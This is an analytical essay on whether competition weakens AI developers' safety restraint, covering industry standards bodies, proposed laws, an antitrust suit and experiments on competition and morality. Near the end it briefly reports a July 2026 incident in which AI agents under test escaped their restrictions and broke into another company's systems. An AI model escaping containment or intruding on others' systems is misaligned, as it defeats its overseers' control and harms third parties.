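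Since May 2026 the five leading American developers have given a government testing centre early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments by then. These tests are useful, but they measure what a model can do, whereas INPO's inspectors also looked at how the people running a plant behaved.

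Peer inspection would be harder to arrange in AI than in nuclear power, where plants used a few well-known designs. The National Commission warned that oil companies might not want rivals to see their technology, and AI developers probably have more to keep secret. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Elon Musk has proposed a milder version, in which American and Chinese developers test one another's models before release. Such tests would reveal less than a two-week inspection of a competitor's offices, but a developer might be tempted to fail a rival's model to delay it. King and Lenox recommended "informed outsiders" as enforcers partly for this reason.

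The greatest obstacle to self-governance in AI is the difficulty of excluding developers that break the rules. A nuclear utility that quit the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would have had trouble getting insurance, but no AI developer needs anyone's approval in the same way. Companies that sell chips and computing power could in principle refuse to supply a developer that broke the rules, but they would lose a very large customer, and some of them develop AI themselves.

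The American government has recently become more involved. On 3 December the White House met six companies, including Meta, that had signed its AI accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these deadlines. But the arrangement is still much weaker than a regulator that can close a plant, and the companies choose and pay the auditors.

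### From a forum to a standards body

The industry already has a common organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work together on safety. Other companies joined later. Members exchange information but don't grade one another, so the forum resembles the conferences of Durkheim's manufacturers more than it does INPO. Musk's xAI was still outside the forum in July 2026, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, and kept releasing models.

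The forum has been useful where its members' interests coincide. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to share information about Chinese companies that copied their models by training on the models' answers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The copying costs American developers a lot of money, so they share an interest in stopping it. Their cooperation shows that rivals can work together against outsiders, but it isn't evidence that they would act against a member.

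In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger arrangement based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and punishes offenders. Developers would at first voluntarily let the new body test their models for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. Most of the board would be independent experts. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI welcomed the plan, while Amodei preferred a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models.

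FINRA's power comes from the law. Almost every firm that sells securities to the American public has to be a member, so expulsion can end its business, and a government agency oversees FINRA. The developers wanted government backing too, but did not get it. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026), and a draft executive order stalled. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push to set up an AI safety organisation* (Li, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information.

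The three companies decided to go ahead without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported in late September that they hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting accidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not explained how it would enforce any of this.

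The plan as reported would improve on the Frontier Model Forum in one important way, by using certified auditors and common rules for reporting accidents to make cheating easier to detect. Responsible Care was weakest at detecting cheating in the 1990s. Li adds that the new body would also work out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made, which could settle some of the disputes that vague promises cause. These everyday practices would place little burden on developers, so members might well keep to them.

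Getting a company to delay a profitable model is harder. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change what companies do unless, among other things, the companies have to fix the faults the testers find. Under the September plan, nobody could force a member to fix a fault, and a member that objected could presumably leave. The planners had not yet decided who could join or whether the body would run tests itself. They did not expect Meta or most developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments, so some of the companies most likely to undercut a careful member could at first carry on as before.

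## The view that only law can hold rivals to restraint

Meta and most developers of open models could ignore the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, and lose nothing. Supporters of binding law think every voluntary scheme has this weakness. A law applies to developers who never agreed to it, so a careful company has less reason to fear that a rival will profit by ignoring the rule.

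### One developer is enough

There are so few frontier developers that one ignoring a norm may undo it, as Bicchieri's theory suggests. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomes voluntary schemes such as the White House accord but argues that a single company backing out of its commitments is enough to endanger the public.

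Law also reduces the disadvantage of being careful first. In the game between two developers, a large enough penalty for any carelessness made care the better choice even for a developer that expected its rival to cheat.

If a law made every leading developer delay its next model by three months, Anthropic's customers could not leave for a newer model from OpenAI or Google. Some might still turn to developers beyond the law's reach, such as Chinese makers of open models.

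In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked the US government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI development.

### What the developers ask for

In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that mainly required developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. In June 2026 Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it had been unclear what form the dangers would take, so stricter laws might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. He now thought the dangers were clear enough for rules like those for aircraft. Under his proposal, independent testers would check large models for risks from cyberattacks,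 biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of a model that failed.

In November he extended this to training and to models that companies use only internally. Common Dreams and InfoCom summarise his five principles for legislation:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
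2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block an unsafe one.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with almost the same access as employees would check whether a company's safeguards are adequate and work as it claims.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could extend the wait.
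5. **Pacing.** The government could stop the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

The third principle would make cheating easier to detect, and a truce between rivals is harder to sustain when detection is slow. The fourth gives a rough idea of how much more a developer will accept when its rivals are bound too. Anthropic's own waiting period lasts only 14 days, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait at least four times as long. Competition may not explain the whole difference, since he describes the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step.

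A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. They want shared standards so that companies that take more precautions don't fall behind, but they leave open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI therefore agrees with Amodei about the problem but doesn't say that law is the solution. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed an industry standard a week earlier.

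Any such limit needs a measure that works across companies. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. But Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide each word into many more tokens, the pieces in which models read text, than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 70 on a logarithmic scale. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their scores per token are 0.7 and 0.5. A limit of 0.6 would stop only the second model. Pachocki accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies. Legislators would have to solve the same problem before they could write Amodei's fifth principle into law.

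Even a selfish developer can sincerely support a law. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players would welcome a rule that moved them from 2 points each to 3 each. But a company can also praise strict laws while lobbying for weak ones. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, accused Anthropic of this. He said its lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an October draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

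Amodei has since promised to make legislation based on his principles one of his top priorities. He says that federal law should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that people should still be able to sue companies that obey it for the harm they cause. Lawsuits can also punish carelessness without a regulator, but they come after the harm, and a company can't fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but isn't enough on its own.

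### Laws that make a company keep its word

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, turned the voluntary safety framework into a legal duty. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how they reduce that risk. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who report serious dangers.

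New York's RAISE Act originally banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature dropped this ban and brought the act much closer to California's law, though developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign the code must set limits on the risk they will accept, and may develop or release a model only if its risks stay within those limits. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, so it has to show another way that it complies with the act.

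| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Published July 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| **Must a company follow its own framework?** | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed |
| **Can it change the framework?** | Yes, if it publishes the changes and its reasons | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but it must give the EU's AI Office its reasons |
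| **Must it hold back a dangerous model?** | Only if its framework says so | Only if its framework says so | Yes, if the risk exceeds the limits it has set |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

All three therefore require a company to follow its own policy, but the company writes the policy and can rewrite it. If a framework allows a developer to go ahead whenever its rivals do, the American laws allow it too. A company can also keep its legal duties separate from its voluntary promises. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so breaching the policy does not automatically break the law.

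The American fines are also tiny. At its October pace of about $81 billion a year, Anthropic earns $1 million every six and a half minutes. By contrast, a fine of 3 per cent of $81 billion would be about $2.4 billion, which could outweigh the profit from an early release.

The state laws are more likely to work by supporting norms. Bicchieri's conditional followers need to know what others are doing, and the laws help them find out by requiring reports and protecting whistleblowers. If California sued a developer for breaking its own framework, the evidence could also damage the company's reputation with customers and recruits, which might cost it far more than the fine.

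### When the law forbids an agreement

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI under this law, on behalf of subscribers across the country. They say the companies largely reached an illegal agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

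The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The Supreme Court took a similar position in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that competitors could not defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

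The plaintiffs may find it harder to prove an agreement. The executives publicly supported a general idea, and companies don't break the law by acting alike if each does so for its own reasons. The plaintiffs accept that any of the companies may slow down on its own, as Huamani reports. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

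If the plaintiffs are right, developers can restrain themselves separately or ask for a law, but they cannot legally agree with one another to slow down. That would rule out the kind of agreement that worked best in Han and colleagues' simulations, in which developers promised to be safe and punished those who cheated. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit might make company lawyers cautious about such agreements. Norms that need no agreement carry less legal risk, but developers may find it hard to build enough trust for a slowdown without discussing it.

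Amodei had foreseen this difficulty and, in his September essay, asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think the companies needed to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Regulators could tell companies which discussions are legally safe, such as those about testing methods, but their guidance would not bind private plaintiffs like these subscribers. An exemption passed by Congress could protect the companies from such lawsuits.

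### Who gains from the rules?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Large companies can afford compliance more easily because a team of lawyers and testers costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, raised a related objection to Amodei's waiver. He said a small group of companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules for such an important technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

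Existing state laws largely avoid the problem by reserving their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A limit on the pace of development would be harder to defend against Sacks' objection. It would keep rivals from overtaking a careful company, but it would also protect whichever company was ahead when it took effect. A challenger could reasonably object even if the limit made everyone safer. Legislators could reduce the unfairness by letting companies behind the frontier catch up before the limit applied to them.

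Regulators may also come to serve the companies they regulate. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, warn that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be. They fear that under Amodei's plan, companies might continue much as before with official approval. This worry finds some support in the nuclear industry, where the American regulator dropped plans to assess how utilities managed their plants and relied on the industry's own institute instead.

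AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests rules that would leave officials less to judge. One would require developers to use perhaps 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, and to publish most of that research. Another would bar them from using an AI model in their research until at least nine months after they finished training it. The group thinks limits on computing power would be harder for a government to misuse against a company it disliked than case-by-case judgements of risk. They would also be cruder, slowing harmless work along with dangerous work. The nine-month rule would be much stricter than Amodei's 60 to 90 days, which Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety organisation, considers too short.

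### Governments in the race

Laws can compel restraint only if governments want it, and governments have rivals of their own. Fortune reports that President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". He has also argued against strict rules, saying that China could catch up. If two governments each prefer to race whatever the other does, they face the same dilemma as the two developers, and a national law does not resolve it between governments.

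Amodei replies that tighter chip export controls would preserve America's lead and give its companies time to be careful. He also thinks that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. The AI Futures Project adds that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have less advanced models to copy. This is plausible to the extent that they depend on copying rather than on their own advances.

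In December 2026 the United States still had no federal law requiring frontier developers to test their models or hold back dangerous ones. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Congress had taken little action. Instead, an executive order in June called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing system.

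Developers may not feel free to refuse, however. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. According to The Information, the administration was refusing in November to release information about the testing arrangement. Developers therefore face some compulsion, but they lack the main advantage a law has over a norm, which is the assurance that the government will treat their rivals the same way.

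Members of Congress have proposed three major bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
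- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

None of the three major bills would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's fifth principle, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and developers could release several generations of models in that time. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive regulations.

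Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which makes a law more likely. But Trump could veto it, and Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him.

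## Does competition weaken moral restraint?

People who think only law can restrain AI developers assume competition weakens any other restraint. Durkheim expected the same wherever no group had authority over the competitors. Amodei's idea of a race to the top implies that competition can also strengthen restraint. Researchers have tested competition's effect on moral behavior with mice, charities, car inspections and a simulated AI race. On average, competition made people behave slightly worse, but its effect varied greatly between situations.

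### The price of a mouse

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) let people in Bonn choose between money and the life of a mouse. Laboratories no longer needed the mice and would have killed them, so everyone who turned down the money saved a mouse. Of 124 people who chose once, on their own, 57 (46 per cent) took €10 and let the mouse die.

Other participants traded. If a buyer and a seller agreed on how to split €20, they received the money and the mouse died. Over ten rounds of bargaining, 26 of the 36 sellers (72 per cent) were willing at least once to accept €10 or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, the share was about 76 per cent, and the price of a mouse's life fell sharply. The differences were small when people traded things of no moral importance. Falk and Szech concluded that trading in a market tends to lower people's moral values. Breyer and Weimann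 (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, replied that the same results supported the opposite conclusion.

The comparison was also flawed because people who chose alone had one chance to take the money, while the sellers had ten. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of bargaining from the effect of repeated chances. They offered students in Zurich up to 20 Swiss francs. If a student took the money, the experimenters withheld a 60-franc donation, enough to pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. Students decided alone or bargained in pairs, either once or ten times. About 100 students made decisions in each version, and the table shows how many would accept 10 francs or less.

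| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Deciding alone** | 41% | 69% |
| **Bargaining in a market** | 42% | 75% |

With only one round, the market made no clear difference, since the gap between 69 and 75 per cent could easily be chance. Repetition made a large difference, even though the share of students who would take the money in any given round stayed about the same throughout. Most students changed their price at least once, and the table counts each of them by their lowest price. Among those who changed, 42 per cent would have accepted 10 francs or less even in the round when their price was highest, and 89 per cent would have done so in the round when it was lowest.

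Someone with a one-in-ten chance of giving in to temptation on each occasion has a 65 per cent chance of giving in at least once over ten occasions. An AI developer that repeatedly has to decide whether a model is ready faces the same problem, even without rivals. Competition could make it worse by pushing the developer to release models more often.

Bartling and colleagues also asked 62 other participants how most people would judge someone who took 20 francs and let the donation lapse. All but one expected most people to call it inappropriate. Evidently, some people will break a norm for a small sum of money even when almost everyone supports it, at least when nobody who matters to them is watching.

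However, bargaining over a split is a mild kind of competition. In these two-person markets, nobody else could close the deal if one partner refused, so a refusal always saved the mouse or paid for the operation. A developer that holds back can't be sure that doing so will prevent harm, because a rival can sell to the same customers.

### Customers who pay for restraint

Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, studied a laboratory market in which competing sellers could offer either a cheap product that cost a bystander money or a more expensive one that did less harm. Many buyers in Switzerland paid extra to avoid the harm, and many sellers offered them the less harmful product. More competition among sellers did not drive that product out of the market.

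But buyers showed less concern for bystanders than people who made a comparable choice outside a market. The harmful product was also more common in Chinese markets than in Swiss ones, although Chinese and Swiss participants showed similar concern for others in non-market choices. Markets can weaken restraint more in one group than in another, even when both start with similar values.

According to *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, a 2019 experiment again found substantial responsibility in markets of this kind. The level of responsibility differed only slightly depending on whether the harm fell on a few people or was spread over many. This is mildly encouraging for AI, which could harm a great many strangers.

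Discussion can strengthen this restraint. *Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior* (Bartling, Valero and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which people in a market took part in public discussion. Afterwards they generally traded more responsibly and were more confident that others supported responsible trade, as Bicchieri's theory would predict.

The effect shrank sharply when people could skip the discussion. AI developers have the same choice, and xAI stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum. The experiments also left out differences in nationality and income among people in a market, which could make agreement harder, according to the University of Zurich's *Socially Responsible Behavior*. American and Chinese developers would have to overcome at least the difference in nationality.

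### Forty-five experiments at once

The answer to whether competition affects morality may depend on what researchers count as competition and what they count as morality. To find out how much it does, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023, *Competition and moral behavior*) invited teams from around the world to design their own experiments. They chose 50 of the 95 proposals at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. Each experiment had a competitive and a non-competitive version. In January 2022, they randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to the 45 experiments, about 400 to each. All the teams had registered their plans in advance, so nobody could drop a disappointing result.

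The designs were very different. In one, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores. In the competitive version, they earned a bonus for reporting a higher score than a rival, which tempted them to lie. In another, people moved sliders on a screen, with or without a £10 prize for the best of 25, and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. In a third, researchers gave out symbolic medals for encoding words, then let people raise or lower one another's earnings.

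Competition worsened behaviour by 0.085 standard deviations on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.022 to 0.147. When Huber and colleagues analysed every experiment in the same way, the figure was 0.086. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect. If someone picked one person at random from those who had competed and one from those who had not, the competitor would have behaved worse about 52 times in 100, assuming that behaviour follows a bell curve.

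The spread of effects between designs was about twice as large as the average effect. Even after allowing for chance, the standard deviation of the effects was between 0.17 and 0.19. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition improves behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten and has a harmful effect of at least 0.2 in about one out of four. A researcher who ran one such experiment could expect anything from a harmful effect of 0.477 to a beneficial one of 0.308. One design, including the one with the mice, is therefore not enough to show whether competition generally weakens moral restraint.

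Huber and colleagues could explain no more than about 6 per cent of the variation in results across the 45 designs by looking at what kind of conduct each team had measured, whether winners earned money, and whether bad behaviour helped people win. The last feature matters most for AI, since a developer that skips a safety test may get ahead by doing so. Bad behaviour affected the chance of winning in 26 of the designs. Competition was not clearly more harmful in those 26, but 45 designs are too few to rule out a difference.

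Even the small average may be too high. The half of the designs that other teams had rated best showed no convincing evidence of harm. In four experiments, people dropped out of the two versions at noticeably different rates, and the estimate for the other 41 was lower, at about 0.065. But the participants were strangers playing online for small sums, and people might behave differently towards a rival they know.

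Losing may affect people's honesty more than competing does. *Does competition make us less moral?* (Isler, 2023) describes an experiment in which people played a number-guessing game against someone else and then had a chance to cheat. The losers became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations, while the winners did not change. The researchers found this only by exploring their data afterwards, and nobody had replicated it when Isler wrote.

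### When customers want leniency

Participants in these experiments rarely lost more than a few pounds by behaving well, but a business that behaves well can lose customers. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 American testing stations. The stations were supposed to fail vehicles that polluted too much, but drivers wanted to pass, and price limits made it harder for stations to attract them by charging less.

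Stations with more competitors passed more vehicles. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle they had failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. The data cover real businesses on a scale no laboratory can match, but competitors were not assigned at random, so stations with more of them may differ in other ways. A high pass rate is also only indirect evidence of cheating.

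The closest parallel in AI is auditing. Under the White House accord, developers choose and pay their outside auditors, much as drivers choose a testing station. If several auditors compete for a few rich clients, a strict one could lose business to a lenient one, and the public would bear the risk. Developers face a weaker form of the same pressure when customers want a model that refuses fewer requests.

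In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, the economist Andrei Shleifer (2004) explained how pressure to act unethically can spread through an industry. If bribing officials cuts a company's costs by 5 per cent, companies that pay bribes can lower their prices. An honest rival then has to do the same, accept smaller profits or go out of business. Shleifer applied this reasoning to both corruption and child labour, and blamed competition rather than greed. The pressure is greatest where misconduct saves a lot of money, companies get away with it, and honest companies have little profit to spare.

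On this account, an industry can become less ethical without anyone's conscience weakening, because the scrupulous companies shrink and the others grow. Experiments that randomly assign people to compete cannot detect this. Competition could therefore have a small effect on individuals in a laboratory but a large effect on an industry.

Shleifer was more hopeful about the long run, arguing that competition makes societies richer and that richer people can better afford to behave ethically and to pay for enforcement. But this effect takes decades, and AI developers replace their models within months.

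### An AI race with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han put people into a simulated AI race. They recruited 471 online workers, of whom 340 finished. Each played the head of a company competing against one other company, and in every round the two players chose simultaneously between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also brought higher immediate earnings, as the table of a player's earnings per round shows.

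| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player is unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and from then on had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied shared the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, someone who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk. Players could see their rival's last move, earnings, risk and position.

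Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that players' general attitude to risk would influence their choices. They found no good evidence for either prediction. Unsafe choices were common in every group. They were about equally common in the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and more common in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later.

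When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players tended to make an unsafe choice after their rival had made one. For a player who had just been safe, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round, so a 50 per cent chance would rise to about 65 per cent. Bicchieri's conditional followers would behave the same way.

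Some pairs may have been more reckless than others, which would also make a player's choices resemble the rival's. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which partly accounted for this, the effect of the rival's last move fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The paper's title mentions falling behind, but the evidence that this led players to make unsafe choices is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one version of the analysis. In another version, the increase was about a quarter and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.113). In the same estimates, the pattern reversed for players who had just been unsafe, who were somewhat more likely to be unsafe again if they were ahead. The experiment therefore gives only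 slight support to Merton's idea that people who can't catch up by permitted means are the most likely to break the rules.

The researchers also tried to explain the choices with a model in which players follow one of four strategies:

- always be safe;
- always be unsafe;
- start safe, then copy the rival's last move;
- start unsafe, then copy the rival's last move.

When successful strategies spread strongly in the model, the most common strategy was to be always unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, to start unsafe and then copy the other player at 60 per cent, and to start safe and then copy at 90 per cent. The first choice matters because two copiers who both start unsafe never become safe. The researchers adjusted the model to match the overall frequency of unsafe choices, and the best match included a lot of random behaviour. They did not identify which strategy each person used,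 so the model offers only a possible explanation of the results.

Two features of the game limit what it can show about moral restraint. Every player had a rival, so there is no way to tell how people would have behaved without one. An unsafe choice also endangered only the player's own winnings, whereas a careless AI developer endangers other people. Someone who gambles freely with their own money might be more careful when other people could be harmed.

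### How standards slip

People in these experiments usually knew which choice was worse, but in an organisation, the idea of what is acceptable can itself change. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. People break a safety rule slightly, nothing goes wrong, and they gradually come to see the breach as normal.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, describe the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had found damage to rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The launch schedule had also slipped several times, and managers came to demand proof that a launch was unsafe rather than proof that it was safe. The night before the launch, the booster manufacturer's engineers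 warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

The managers believed the launch was safe, so they weren't knowingly risking lives to meet the schedule. This is a problem for the view that incentives decide what developers do, because people can't weigh a risk they don't recognise, and a penalty for carelessness has less effect on those who think they are being careful.

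A run of successes can also be poor evidence of safety. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Even if every flight had carried a 1-in-50 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 flights without one would have been about 62 per cent.

Barkett and colleagues describe four causes of drift, and argue that AI companies have all of them:

- **Production pressure.** Rivalry between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety tests look like obstacles.
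- **False assurance from past success.** A company treats the release of one model without a catastrophe as evidence that its tests are good enough for the next.
- **Structural secrecy.** Safety researchers and the executives who approve releases work in separate parts of the company, so warnings may not reach the people who could act on them.
- **Weak independent oversight.** Companies largely write their own safety policies and test their own models.

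This is an argument by analogy with *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, all cases that ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues accept that such cases can show how drift works but not how often it leads to disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and railways, which found similar patterns in every industry. The review makes it more plausible that AI companies are vulnerable, but it isn't evidence that their standards have slipped.

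Competition was an obvious cause in only one of the three disasters. To answer a new Airbus model quickly, Boeing modified an old aircraft instead of designing a new one, then relied on software to correct how the modified plane handled. NASA was under pressure from its own schedule, and the nuclear utilities mostly did not compete for customers. Organisations can evidently drift without rivals, so a law that slowed every AI developer equally might relieve some pressure without stopping the drift.

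There is less direct evidence from AI. Barkett and colleagues mention safety researchers who left their companies in protest, and an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents under test escaped their restrictions and broke into another company's systems. The resignations show that some insiders thought products were taking priority over safety. The incident was a containment failure, which can happen even if a company hasn't lowered its standards. Better evidence would come from comparing what the same company required before each of several releases, and checking whether it relaxed a requirement because earlier models had caused no harm.

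A company can also make drift harder. Barkett and colleagues recommend that it record every safety objection, answer each one in writing and give its safety staff the power to delay a release. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's public report on its jailbreak safeguards had a similar effect. A written record makes gradual change harder because somebody has to notice the change and defend it.

### From players to companies

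Competition by itself seems to weaken an individual's restraint by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This effect is too small to support a general claim that competitors lose their morals unless some group has authority over them. But the average is a poor guide to AI development, where the conditions that seem to make people behave worse are common. Developers fall behind, see rivals cut corners, and have customers who may reward leniency. The evidence on the first two conditions comes mostly from patterns that researchers noticed after the fact, and the evidence on the third comes from studies of garages rather than AI developers.

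It is also difficult to generalize from these players to companies, even though many of the players were working adults rather than students. A delay can cost a developer billions of dollars, a far greater temptation than 20 francs. But companies have employees who can object or resign, and journalists who report on them, while the players were anonymous. Nobody knows how far these differences cancel out, and there is no way to convert a fraction of a standard deviation into weeks of safety testing.

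The experiments are more useful for identifying which situations to worry about. If company leaders respond to a rival's last move as the players did, a visible breach by one developer could do more damage than years of ordinary competition. Companies can also replace people who hold back, so a developer's conduct may depend more on whom it promotes than on how competition changes its staff.

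## Have AI developers kept their safety pledges?

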